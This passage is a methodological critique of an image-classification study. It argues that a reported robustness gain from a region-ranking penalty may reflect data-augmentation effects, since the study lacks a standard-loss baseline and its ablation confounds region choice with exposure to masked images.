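Even if the gain is reliable, it might have a simpler cause. Training with the penalty exposes the model to transformed and partly hidden photographs and rewards the correct class, much as ordinary data augmentation does. The study has no run that uses the same images with only a standard classification loss. It does compare the full penalty with a version that omits the ranking of regions, and accuracy on noisy images is 53.12% with the ranking and 45.46% without it. On the other kinds of corruption, accuracy differs by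 only 0.09 to 1.49 points. The ranking term therefore seems to help with noise, but it also exposes the model to many more masked images, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing the right regions caused the improvement.
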